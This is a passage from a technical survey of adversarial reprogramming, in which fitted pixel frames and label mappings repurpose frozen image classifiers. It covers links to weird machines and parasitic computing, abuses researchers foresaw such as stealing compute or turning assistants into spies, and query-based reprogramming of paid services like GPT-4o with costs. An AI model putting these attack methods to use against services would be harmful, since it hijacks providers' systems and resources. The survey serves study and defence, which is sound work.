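Elsayed and colleagues compare reprogrammed networks to weird machines, a concept from computer security that Sergey Bratus and others developed. A weird machine is the unintended computer that an attacker finds inside a piece of software and controls by sending it carefully chosen inputs. In *Exploit Programming* (2011), Bratus, Locasto and colleagues wanted to bring together hackers' practical skill in programming such machines and the theory of computation.

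A buffer overflow is a typical example. Suppose a program reserves 16 characters for a user's name but does not check the name's length. An attacker enters a longer name, and the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction that the computer should run next. In return-oriented programming, the attacker fills this memory with the addresses of short pieces of code already in the software, and the computer runs the pieces one after another. The attacker has added only data, but the data determine which existing instructions run and in what order.

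This is close to Elsayed and colleagues' view. The attacker supplies only pixels, and the network's unchanged weights do the computing. The researchers note that, unlike a buffer overflow exploit, which may give an attacker control of the whole computer, an adversarial program works only within the network and gives no access to the machine running it.

Another difficulty is telling weird behaviour from normal behaviour. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) defines the difference precisely for software compiled from a programming language into machine code. An attack on the compiled program is an exploit if no attacker working within the rules of the original language could cause the same behaviour. The weird machine is the set of behaviours that such exploits produce. In the example, the language might guarantee that text never spills out of its reserved space, while the machine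 code has no such guarantee.

An image classifier has no similar pair of levels. Any grid of valid pixel values is a permitted input, and any of the 1,000 labels is a permitted output. The counting frame breaks no rule about what the network may compute, so the frame is hard to call an exploit in this strict sense.

It better fits a looser description from Bratus and Shubina's *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, in which the only technical difference between exploit programming and normal programming is that an exploit creates computation the target's engineers did not anticipate. The engineers who trained Inception V3 presumably did not anticipate that it would count squares. But by this standard, much of engineers' reuse of trained networks for new purposes is also exploit programming.

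*Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) applies the concept of a weird machine to platforms that connect several AI components. Two processing stages that each work correctly can form a weird machine when one feeds into the other. The paper contrasts these platforms with classical weird machines, whose instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out, stays the same between the attacker's analysis and the attack. A frozen network also stays the same during that time, but nobody has a list of its operations.

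### Parasitic computing

Elsayed and colleagues' comparison with parasitic computing is closer in some respects, because parasitic computing involves no break-in. Freeh, one of the technique's inventors, describes it in *Computing with the TCP checksum* as one computer, the parasite, extracting computation from another, the host. Freeh and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame demonstrated it in 2001 with ordinary web servers.

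Their method uses the checksum, a number that lets a computer detect whether a message was damaged on its way through the internet. The sender calculates it from the contents of the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the receiver discards the message. The parasite sends many possible solutions to a problem, each in a message whose checksum is correct only if the solution is. As a simplified example, suppose the parasite wants two numbers that add up to 7 and the checksum is the sum of the numbers in the message. It sends the pairs (1, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 4), each with the checksum 7. Only the computer that receives (3, 4) accepts the message and replies.

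The host performs a calculation that it would perform for anyone, but the parasite has given the result a second meaning. The label mapping similarly makes "tiger shark" mean "four". The parasite's designer knows exactly what the host computes for a checksum and can design each message by hand. Making Inception V3 count takes more preparation because no one knows in advance how to do it, so the attacker has to search for a frame that works.

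Parasitic computing was not a practical way to steal computing power. The Kurzweil Library's *Parasite corrals computer power* reports that sending the messages took more effort than it saved.

Fitting an adversarial program also takes computation. To fit the digit program for Inception V3, Elsayed and colleagues passed 24 million pictures through the network and computed gradients for each one. An attacker who did this on their own computers would have to classify more than 24 million digits on somebody else's before they stole more computation than they had used for fitting. A small network trained for the task could read the digits with much less computation in total.

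### Abuses that the researchers foresaw

The most direct abuse that Elsayed and colleagues describe is the theft of computing resources from an online service, as in their example of the photo service that solves CAPTCHAs. They consider it more dangerous for an attacker to make a service perform a task that violates its provider's ethical rules. An early version of the paper also mentions mining cryptocurrency and reprogramming someone's phone with an image or a sound file. The phone's digital assistant might have access to its owner's email, calendar and credit cards. The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019 omits both examples but still mentions turning assistants into "spies or spam bots".

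These scenarios go well beyond the experiments. The classifier only has to output a label to read a digit. To spy on a phone's owner, an attacker would have to make an assistant carry out a series of actions with real data, and an ImageNet classifier can't take actions.

The closest thing to a real case is a demonstration by researchers. Shepherd's *Three Paper Thursday* describes how Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) reprogrammed two commercial online image-classification services to analyse medical images for less than $24. They used only the services' responses to their queries, without access to the models' weights. This shows that an outsider can reprogram a commercial service, but it is not evidence that criminals do so.

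Reports on the security of AI systems have mostly repeated the original examples. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues list reprogramming among the ways attackers can make a machine-learning system fail, citing the counting experiment and the hypothetical attack on CAPTCHAs. They point out that the attacker needs no special privileges, because they send queries the same way as anyone else. *AI Product Security* (2023) still described stealing computing resources and passing secret messages as things malicious actors could do.

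Companies did not seem to regard reprogramming as an urgent threat. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and none chose reprogramming. Each organisation could choose only one attack, so the answers do not show that they considered reprogramming harmless. The sample also contained many security companies and no start-ups.

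Whether a perturbation is a program may have legal consequences. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer by knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command". Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that reprogramming queries count as "code" or "commands" and impair the system's integrity or availability. They conclude that reprogramming would violate this provision on its face, but merely making a classifier give a wrong answer would not.

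The distinction is open to question. The law also covers "information", so a query could fall under it without being a program. The argument therefore depends mainly on damage, but a reprogramming query leaves the model unchanged, as an ordinary adversarial example does. An attacker who sent enough queries to slow down the service would be easier to accuse of causing damage, though a large number of ordinary pictures could also slow it down.

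### What a program usually does

Elsayed and colleagues do not give a general definition of a program. In ordinary computing, a program has at least four features that one can look for in an adversarial program:

| Feature | What it would mean for a frame | What the experiments showed |
|---|---|---|
| It can be reused on new data | The frame gives right answers for pictures not used to fit it | Yes for digits and CIFAR-10; the counting test says little |
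| It selects one of several computations | Different frames make one network answer different questions about the same picture | Only in part |
| It can be combined with other programs | The attacker can build a larger program from smaller ones | Not tested |
| It runs on a specified machine | The frame has a definite effect on a particular network | Yes, but nobody knows the network's instructions |

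The evidence for reuse is the strongest. On digits, fitting and test accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points for all six networks, and three of the networks did better on the test images.

As for selection, one network performed several tasks, depending on the frame. All the tasks used the same ten labels, so "tiger shark" could mean four squares in one frame and a particular digit in another. But each task also had its own pictures. Elsayed and colleagues did not put digits into the counting frame or squares into the digit frame, so their results don't show how much of the change in behaviour came from the frame rather than the pictures.

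A more direct test would put the same digit into two frames. Suppose an attacker fits one frame for testing whether a digit is odd and another for testing whether it is greater than four. In both, "tench" means yes and "goldfish" means no. If the network labels a 6 "goldfish" in the first frame and "tench" in the second, and is similarly accurate on other digits, the frame must determine which task the network performs, because everything else is the same.

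Elsayed and colleagues discuss combining programs only as a possibility, and for a different type of network, the recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and carries information from one step to the next. Some recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and memory they could perform any computation a computer can. To build any such computation, an attacker would need only inputs that cause a few simple operations, such as adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1 from it, and moving to a different part of the input if the counter is zero. To add 3 and 2, for example, the network would repeatedly subtract 1 from the first counter and add 1 to the second, until the first reached zero and the second contained 5.

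The image classifiers in the experiments could not run such a loop because they process each picture once and keep nothing for the next one. An attacker could use a classifier to count the squares in two pictures, but would have to add the results on their own computer. The attacker also can't simply overlay two frames, because both need the same pixels. Elsayed and colleagues did not demonstrate any of the simple operations on a recurrent network, so combining adversarial programs remained a proposal.

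An adversarial program depends on the network that runs it. The researchers fitted a new program for each network, and those for the Inception networks looked different from those for the ResNets. They took this as a sign that how a program works depends partly on the network's architecture. The ResNet programs also had a similar coarse texture whatever the task.

But Inception V3 has no manual like the one that lists an ordinary processor's instructions and lets a programmer work out what a new program will do before running it. The attacker has to test a frame to find out what it does, and cannot edit it by hand to make it count to twelve instead of ten. To make that change, the attacker would have to draw new example pictures, add two labels to the mapping and fit the frame again.

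## The view that a perturbation adapts inputs to features the model already has

Many researchers who use adversarial reprogramming do not intend it as an attack. They call it model reprogramming, or visual prompting when the inputs are images, and treat it as a form of transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) that needs few resources. In their view, most of the ability comes from the frozen network, and the perturbation converts new inputs into a form the network can use.

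### Reprogramming as transfer learning

A network trained on ImageNet has learned to detect edges, textures, parts of objects and whole objects. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an added pattern that makes medical images activate whichever of these features help with diagnosis. A label mapping then turns the network's outputs into diagnoses. Elsayed and colleagues found that trained networks are mostly much easier to reprogram than random ones, which supports this view. Their success with shuffled digits is harder to explain this way.

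Engineers usually reuse a network by fine-tuning it, which means training some or all of its weights further on the new task. Reprogramming doesn't change the weights, so one stored copy of the network can serve many tasks. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out another advantage, which is that the network can't lose what it learned in its original training. The number of values to adjust depends on the size of the image, not the network. A frame around a 32-by-32 picture in a 224-by-224 image has 147,456 values, whether the network is ResNet-18, with 11.7 million weights, or ResNeXt-101, with 88.8 million.

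The saving in computation is much smaller, because every step still sends gradients back through the whole network. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) timed several methods on classifying 102 kinds of flowers. Fitting a frame for ResNet-18 took 14 or 20 minutes, depending on the label mapping, and full fine-tuning took 33. A linear probe, which trains only a new final layer on the network's existing features, took 15.

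Frames were also less accurate than linear probes and full fine-tuning. Over twelve tasks, Chen and colleagues' best frames for ResNet-18 averaged 40.6%, compared with 67.9% for linear probes and 83.8% for full fine-tuning. Part of the gap comes from picture size, since the framed pictures were at most 128 pixels wide and the other two methods used 224. On a medical dataset with 931 training examples, reprogramming ResNet-18 reached 76.9%, compared with 60.6% for full fine-tuning. But fine-tuning was more accurate on the same data with two larger networks, and the test set had only 104 examples.

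### Perturbations and prompts in one framework

Ye and colleagues argue that three research communities have been studying the same operation under different names. The first works on model reprogramming, the second on prompt tuning, and the third on written prompts, including those that contain worked examples of the task. In prompt tuning, an engineer optimises a few lists of numbers and inserts them among the embeddings that a model computes from its input. All three methods redirect a frozen model by changing what it receives or how people interpret its output. Ye and colleagues argue that this is possible because of the same sensitivity to inputs that makes adversarial examples work.

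They classify each method by four properties: the format of the change, its location, the operator that combines it with the input, and whether the output needs translating. Typical cases look like this:

| | Model reprogramming | Prompt tuning | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Numbers found by optimisation | Numbers found by optimisation | Words, usually chosen by a person |
| Location | The raw input | The embeddings or a later layer | The text that the model reads |
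| Operator | Added to the input or placed around it | Joined to the embeddings | Joined to the user's text |
| Output | Usually needs a label mapping | Depends on the task | Often usable as it is |

The counting frame belongs in the left column. It is useful to compare it to the written prompt "How many squares are there?", given to a vision-language model with every picture, because both are fixed additions that work on many inputs. The framework sorts methods by where the change goes and how people apply it, so methods that match on both points can still work differently inside the model. Developers train chat models to follow written instructions, but nobody trained Inception V3 to respond to coloured frames.

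### From an arbitrary list of labels to a learned layer

If the result depends mostly on features the network already has, it should also depend heavily on how the network's outputs are mapped to labels. Researchers have tested this by changing the mapping while still fitting a perturbation.

Elsayed and colleagues matched ImageNet labels to the new task's classes arbitrarily. Frequency-based mapping instead first runs the network on the new task's training images, each placed inside a blank frame. It counts how often the network gives each ImageNet label to each new class, then pairs labels and classes greedily, starting with the highest count. If the network labels most images of one kind of flower "daisy", "daisy" will stand for that flower.

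Fitting the frame changes the labels that the network outputs, so a pairing made beforehand becomes outdated. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the count after every pass through the training data, which made the pairings easier to understand. Repeated counting paired the oxeye daisy with "daisy" instead of "hen", the label chosen by the frequency-based method. It paired marigolds with "orange", a fruit of similar colour and shape.

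All these mappings still allow only one ImageNet label per class. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, show what this loses. In CIFAR-10, "moving van" was the best match for both trucks and cars, but the greedy pairing had already given it to trucks. They replace the list with a table of weights. If d(s, t) is the number of training images from new class t that receive the old label s, the weight that connects them is

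ω(s, t) = d(s, t) / (λ + Σ d(s, t′)), with the sum over all new classes t′.

They then rescale the weights for each new class so that they add up to 1. The score for class t is the sum of all the network's logits, each multiplied by its weight for t. The constant λ, which they set to 1, reduces the influence of labels that the network rarely outputs.

Suppose the training set has three pictures of dogs and one of a cat. The network labels two of the dogs "cocker spaniel", the other dog "English springer" and the cat "Egyptian cat". The weights for "dog" are 2/3 for cocker spaniel and 1/2 for English springer, or 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling. A one-to-one mapping would have kept cocker spaniel and ignored English springer. In a refined version, Cai and colleagues add up the probabilities of several top labels for each image instead of counting only the highest.

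Finally, an engineer can use gradient descent to train the frame together with a linear layer that computes the new classes from all 1,000 logits. The table gives each method's accuracy on ResNet-18, both averaged over the twelve tasks and for three individual tasks. SVHN is a collection of house-number digits cut from street photographs.

| Label mapping | Average | Flowers | Pets | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
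| Arbitrary | 27.2% | 11.0% | 9.3% | 73.5% |
| Frequency-based | 37.2% | 20.0% | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Frequency-based, repeated | 40.6% | 27.9% | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| Table of weights | 45.3% | 44.4% | 69.8% | 74.5% |
| Table of weights, refined | 46.7% | 50.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Learned linear layer | 56.3% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% |

Every row includes a fitted frame, so the average more than doubles from the first row to the last because of the label mapping. The pets column shows why the mapping matters, since ImageNet contains many of the same dog and cat breeds and the network could already tell them apart. With an arbitrary label mapping, the frame has to make the network classify a beagle as something unrelated, which it mostly fails to do.

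On SVHN, the first five mappings gave nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet has no labels for digits, so no pairing is much more natural than another. Without a fitted frame, an arbitrary mapping should get about one digit in ten right. The frame raised this to 73.5%, so on this task changing the input worked better than training a linear probe on the same network's ordinary features, which reached 65.0% with larger pictures.

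### Leaving the input alone

Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, ask how much of the task can be done without fitting a perturbation. They leave the perturbation at its starting value, run each training image through the network once, and compute the label mapping directly from the outputs, without using gradients.

Their method is a form of linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Let z be the list of 1,000 logits for an image. For each new class c, the method computes the average list μ_c and the class's share of the training images, π_c. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which records how much each logit varies within a class and which logits rise and fall together. The score for class c is

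g_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c,

and the class with the highest score is the answer. Apart from a constant for each class, this is a weighted sum of the logits, the same form as a learned linear layer.

An example with two logits shows what the covariance adds. Suppose trucks have average logits of 10 for "moving van" and 4 for "sports car", while cars average 10 and 6. The top label is "moving van" for both, so counting top labels cannot separate them. The obvious alternative is to answer "car" when the "sports car" logit is above 5.

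Now suppose that the two logits tend to rise together, with a variance of 4 each and a covariance of 3. If trucks and cars are equally common, the formula simplifies to answering "car" when

8 × (sports car) − 6 × (moving van) + 20 > 0.

A picture with a "moving van" logit of 13 and a "sports car" logit of 6.5 gives −6, so the answer is "truck", even though 6.5 is above 5. The "moving van" logit is 3 above average, and when it is that high, the "sports car" logit would typically be 6.25 for a truck and 8.25 for a car. The picture's 6.5 is much closer to 6.25.

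The estimated covariance can be unreliable because there are 1,000 logits and sometimes few training images. Li and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of Σ and a simpler matrix that treats all logits as unrelated and equally variable. They try six weightings and keep the one that does best on validation images. Averaging matters most when data are scarce. With 16 images per class on the image-text model CLIP, accuracy averaged 77.2%, compared with 72.7% for the raw covariance.

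On ResNet-18, the method averaged 68.6% over the twelve tasks. The best earlier mapping that did not need gradients reached 46.7%, and the learned linear layer reached 56.3%, both with a fitted frame. But Li and colleagues took those two figures from Cai and colleagues, who had used smaller pictures. In the older layout, each picture kept its original size, which was only 32 by 32 pixels for four of the tasks, while Li and colleagues enlarged every picture to 192 by 192. They also report results with matching picture sizes, including some for an overlay, a perturbation added on top of a picture that fills the whole image:

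| Network and layout | Refined table of weights | Learned linear layer | No fitted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frame, original picture sizes | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, frame, original picture sizes | 53.8% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-18, overlay, full-size pictures | 50.7% | 60.8% | 69.1% |

About 14 points of the headline result on ResNet-18 therefore come from enlarging the images. The method still beats the table of weights in every row, but beats the learned layer only in the last row.

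Even that result does not show that fitting a perturbation is harmful or useless. A learned linear layer with a blank overlay could represent essentially the same rule that Li and colleagues compute, so if 200 passes of training reached a lower accuracy, the training probably overfitted or settled on a poor solution. A better-trained layer might have matched the 69.1%.

The figure is less surprising given that the linear probes of Chen and colleagues averaged 67.9% on the same twelve tasks. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 logits as weighted sums of 512 hidden features, so a linear rule on the logits is also a linear rule on those features. Li and colleagues have in effect found a fast way to fit a linear probe using only the model's outputs. Their method is much faster than fitting a perturbation. On the flower task with CLIP and 16 images per class, it took 17 seconds and reached 94.0%, while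 the refined table of weights took 5,020 seconds and reached 72.7%.

### What the perturbation still contributes

SVHN is the clear exception. Without a fitted perturbation, Li and colleagues reached 72.3%, against 82.1% for the learned layer with a fitted frame. In the older layout, where the learned layer's result is directly comparable, they reached only 50.8%. Traffic signs show a similar pattern with an overlay, at 75.9% against 89.5%. ImageNet's categories are a poor guide to either task, and they conclude that the network's outputs do not separate the new classes well until something changes the input.

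They tested this directly by computing the label mapping for SVHN, freezing it, and then fitting only the perturbation for up to 20 passes through the data:

| Network and perturbation | Before fitting | After fitting, with the mapping frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frame | 72.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, frame | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-18, overlay | 60.6% | 83.4% |

Only the perturbation changed, so it accounts for the whole gain. The overlay may help more because it changes the pixels of the digit itself. It also has nearly four times as many adjustable values as the 16-pixel frame.

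On most other tasks, fitting the perturbation added little. When Li and colleagues also let the mapping adjust gradually, the average gain from fitting over fourteen tasks was between 0.6 and 2.4 points. With ResNet-18 and an overlay, the version with no fitting did better on the validation images in 79% of runs.

These small gains measure what a perturbation adds when the mapping has already been fitted as well as possible to the unperturbed outputs, not what it does when the mapping is fixed in advance. In the counting experiment, the list of ten labels contains nothing learned from the pictures, so the frame has to supply everything specific to the task. Li and colleagues have moved the learning from the input to the output. Their mapping for the flower task has 102,000 weights, one for each pair of 1,000 logits and 102 flowers. That is almost the same as the number of adjustable values,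 101,376, in a frame around the 128-by-128 flower pictures in the older layout.

This also affects the comparison with programs. A mapping with 102,000 fitted weights, unlike the list of ten labels, is complex enough to do part of the task itself. High accuracy with such a mapping is good evidence that the network's outputs contain the information the task needs, but it reveals little about the perturbation.

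### Reprogramming through a paid interface

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, describe the method behind their cheap demonstration on two commercial services. It estimates the gradient from the change in the loss when the user alters the perturbation P slightly in random directions:

∇L(P) ≈ (d/q) · Σᵢ [(L(P + μuᵢ) − L(P)) / μ] · uᵢ

Here d is the number of adjustable values, u₁ to u_q are random directions of length 1, and μ is a small step. Each estimate takes q + 1 queries per training image, and the user needs many estimates. On three medical tasks (autism, diabetic eye disease and skin cancer), Tsai and colleagues report accuracy comparable to reprogramming with full access to the model. Their method also did better than ordinary transfer learning, which tends to work poorly with few training images.

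Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, found that this approach is expensive and does not work well on some newer models. Their alternative uses a second, freely available network on the user's own computer:

1. Send each training image to the paid service once and record the probabilities it returns.
2. Add a linear layer to the local network and train it to reproduce those probabilities.
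3. Freeze the local network and the new layer, and fit a frame for them with ordinary gradients.
4. Classify new images on the local network, without paying for further queries.

They tested it on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures showing ten types of land use, with 16 training images per type. The paid services were GPT-4o and a commercial image classifier from the company Clarifai. The comparison includes BlackVIP, a query-based method that generates a different perturbation for each image and so is not universal. Costs cover both fitting and classifying 8,100 test images:

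| Method | GPT-4o | Cost | Clarifai | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.4% | $14.60 | Not possible | – |
| Tsai and colleagues | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| Local network | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on GPT-4o to its low sensitivity to such perturbations. A small search budget could also explain them, but this is less likely because the method of Tsai and colleagues also failed on the open model LLaVA with roughly a million queries, lowering accuracy only from 40.1% to 34.1%. On GPT-4o, the method had about 32,000 queries for fitting, estimated from the test set's price per image.

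In the local method, the frame acts only on the user's own network, so it does not reprogram the paid service. Much of the accuracy also comes from the user's network. In a test with CLIP as the service, reprogramming the local network without querying CLIP gave 70.6% accuracy on EuroSAT, and copying CLIP's answers before reprogramming raised this to 85.7%. The method can also do worse than the service it replaces. On food photographs, it reached 68.8%, while CLIP without adaptation reached 85.9%.

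The same test shows how much a frame can contribute when the mapping is fixed. CLIP's outputs were already probabilities for the ten types of land use, so there was no label mapping to fit. After copying CLIP's answers, the local network classified 45.6% of the pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues then froze the network and fitted only the frame, using the correct labels of the 160 training images, which raised accuracy to 85.7%.

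## Whether a perturbation changes how the network processes its input

Zhang and colleagues' frame improved a frozen network's answers on satellite pictures. Such a frame could add a fixed amount to each label's score, whatever the picture shows, as a shared direction does in the simplest case. It could instead change which parts of the picture raise and lower the scores, as we would expect a program to do. An adapter might do either, but only with features that the network already computes.

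### The linear case

Elsayed and colleagues use a linear model to show that reprogramming takes more than a shift. Suppose the model receives a picture x and a program t, each a list of numbers, and its output is

v · x + u · t,

where v and u are fixed weights. Once the attacker has chosen t, the second term is the same number for every picture. Replacing x with another picture x′ changes the output by v · (x′ − x), and t does not appear in that expression. The program can push the model towards one answer, but it can't change how much weight the model gives to any part of the picture. Reprogramming must therefore exploit a network's nonlinear behaviour, whereas a linear approximation is enough to find ordinary adversarial examples.

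This argument applies to a single output. With many labels, the constant terms in the scores also determine which labels can have the highest score. Suppose a linear classifier gives four labels the scores 10 + a, 10 − a, b and −b, where a and b are features of the picture with values between −1 and 1. The label depends on whether a is positive. If a program adds 20 to the last two scores, the label depends instead on whether b is positive, even though each score still responds to the picture exactly as before. Such a program would be a pure adapter, because it only selects from what the model already computes.

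In principle, the earlier example of a counting frame that only shifts scores could extend from two labels to all ten. Suppose each square adds 1 to the score for "tench", 2 to the score for "goldfish", and so on up to 10 for "ostrich". The frame could then subtract k²/2 from the score of the k-th label. With three squares, "goldfish" would get 6 − 2 = 4, "white shark" 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and "tiger shark" 12 − 8 = 4, so the correct label would win, as it would for every other count. But this works only if each square raises the score of every label more than that of the label before it. If a square raised the score for "tench" more than the score for "ostrich", no constants could put "tench" ahead at one square and "ostrich" ahead at ten.

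The ten labels have nothing to do with counting, so the chance that their responses are in the right order is one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. All six networks counted correctly more than 97% of the time. Fixed shifts are therefore an unlikely explanation, but they remain possible because the networks' actual scores need not rise linearly with the number of squares, and Elsayed and colleagues did not report the ten scores for a blank frame.

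### What one nonlinearity adds

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to escape the linear argument. Take a network that computes

relu(x) + relu(−x − t),

where x is the input and t is the program:

| | t = 0 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| x = −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The network gives the same output for 1 and −1 when t = 0, but different outputs when t = 2. The program only subtracts a constant, but it does so before the second unit's ReLU, and this switches the unit off for x = −1.

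The program's effect now depends on the input. It changes the output by 0 when x is 1 and by −1 when x is −1. The difference between these two effects, called an interaction, is 1. In a linear model, the interaction is always 0. It is also 0 if a score is the sum of one function of the perturbation and one function of everything else, as Jetley and colleagues found for their striped pattern.

Even a small perturbation can cause an interaction. In the example, t = 1 already switches the unit off for x = −1, and an even smaller perturbation can switch off a unit that is barely active. Almost any perturbation of a deep network switches some units on or off, so the interaction will rarely be exactly zero. The interaction matters if the network's answers depend on it.

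### When one program suits many inputs

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) looked for conditions under which one program can work on every input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the program's pixels, averaged over the pictures. If the loss is roughly linear in the program δ, adding δ changes the average loss by about δ · g. Each pixel can take values from −1 to 1, so the best program sets every pixel to whichever of these extremes lowers the loss. This reduces the average loss by about the L1 norm of g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

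Suppose there are two pictures and a program of three pixel values. The best shared program is (−1, 1, 1):

| | Gradient | Loss reduction with its own best program | Loss reduction with the shared program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Picture 2 | (0.3, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | (0.35, −0.05, −0.05) | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Zheng and colleagues measure alignment as the ratio of the two averages, 0.45/0.65 ≈ 0.69, which is the share of the possible improvement that remains when all pictures have to use the same program. The ratio is below 1 because the two pictures' gradients point the same way for the first pixel value but opposite ways for the other two. Gradients can be fully aligned without being similar. The alignment of (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) is 1, because each gradient is zero where the other is not.

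Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on fourteen tasks with three architectures: AlexNet, EfficientNet and a small network called CWNet. They used only the scores of ten labels, fitted each frame to 5,000 pictures and tested it on 1,000 others. Seven of the tasks used AlexNet:

| Original training | New task | Accuracy in a blank frame | Accuracy with the program | Alignment before fitting | Alignment after fitting |
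|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 2.5% | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 11.6% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 12.8% | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 9.9% | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| None | Chinese digits | 9.0% | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| None | MNIST | 11.8% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

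The fifth row surprised the researchers, who had expected that a network trained to classify handwritten Chinese digits would be easy to repurpose to classify Arabic ones. Despite much tuning, it mostly failed. CWNet did no better, at 19.1%. A network trained on photographs of animals and objects was a far better starting point. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function, even if its architecture could support a complex one, and that this function is hard for an attacker to repurpose. The result counts against any version of the adapter view in which success depends on how similar the two tasks are, but it is compatible with a version in which success depends on how varied the network's features are.

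Larger frames raised accuracy, as the theory predicts, because the L1 norm sums over more pixels. On MNIST, the ImageNet version of AlexNet was 76.5% accurate with a program 64 pixels wide, 84.6% at 128 pixels and 90.1% at 224.

The evidence for alignment is harder to interpret. Across the fourteen tasks, accuracy correlated at 0.98 with alignment after fitting but did not correlate significantly with alignment before it. The networks that read Chinese digits had the highest alignment at the start, about 92%, and were among the worst at the end. Before fitting, these networks gave most digits the same few labels, so lowering the scores of those labels would help with nearly every picture. Once the program has done that, correcting the remaining errors probably requires conflicting changes to it.

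Englert and Lazić argue in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that the correlation after fitting is unsurprising, and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success. The correlation could also arise because high accuracy can raise the alignment, even if alignment did not contribute to the accuracy. Suppose 100 pictures have equally large gradients in unrelated directions, so the alignment is about 1/√100 = 0.1. If the network then classifies 96 of them correctly with high confidence, the gradients of those 96 almost vanish. The alignment then depends almost entirely on the other four, and rises to about 1/√4 = 0.5.

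### How a linear analysis can describe a nonlinear effect

Zheng and colleagues treat the loss as linear in the program for each picture separately, with a different gradient for each picture. This is consistent with Elsayed and colleagues' finding that a linear model can't be reprogrammed, because Zheng and colleagues don't assume that the network is linear in the picture and the program together.

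A network that outputs x · t, the product of two single-number inputs, illustrates the difference. For any given x, the output is linear in t. But t also acts as the weight on x, so the output rises with x when t = 1 and falls with x when t = −1. The gradient with respect to t is x, so it differs from input to input, whereas in the linear model v · x + u · t it is u for every input. The network's nonlinearity thus enters Zheng and colleagues' analysis through the differences between the gradients gᵢ.

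The gᵢ also differ because they are gradients of the loss, which depends on each picture's correct label. Even in a linear classifier, pictures with different labels have different loss gradients. Detecting an interaction would require comparing the gradients of the scores instead.

The approximation is also reliable only for small changes, unless the network is nearly linear, but a frame can use the full range of pixel values. In the Chinese-digit version of AlexNet, the alignment of the gradients fell from 92% with the blank frame to 5% with the fitted one. The loss was therefore not linear between the two frames, because a linear loss would have kept the gradients constant.

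### Random weights

An untrained network has random weights and no learned features, so it is a hard case for the adapter view. Elsayed and colleagues fitted digit frames to untrained versions of their six architectures. Accuracy was between 10% and 19% for four of them, 45% for Inception V3 and 93% for ResNet V2 50. They concluded that the original task matters but were unsure of the reason. The random weights may have been poorly scaled, so that signals grew or faded as they passed through the network. As with the low CIFAR-10 scores, they could not tell whether the optimiser was the cause.

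Englert and Lazić prove that an attacker can make some networks with random weights perform a new task. Their network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units, and its output is the sum of aⱼ · relu(wⱼ · x) over all the units. The weights wⱼ are random, and each aⱼ is positive or negative with equal probability. The new task has two classes. Inputs in the first class are noisy copies of a pattern φ, made of positive and negative values of equal size, and inputs in the second are noisy copies of −φ. The attacker wants a positive output for the first class and a negative one for the second.

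A unit is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive, because it then pushes the output in the right direction. About half of the units are unhelpful. The attacker chooses a program p such that wⱼ · p is zero for every helpful unit and strongly negative for every unhelpful one. This puts k conditions on d pixel values, and a solution almost certainly exists if k ≤ d.

Take four units and the pattern φ = (1, 1, 1, 1), without noise. The program is (0, 0, −2, 2):

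| Unit | Output for φ, without and with the program | Output for −φ, without and with the program |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x₁), helpful | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| −relu(−x₂), helpful | 0 → 0 | −1 → −1 |
| −relu(x₃), unhelpful | −1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| relu(−x₄), unhelpful | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
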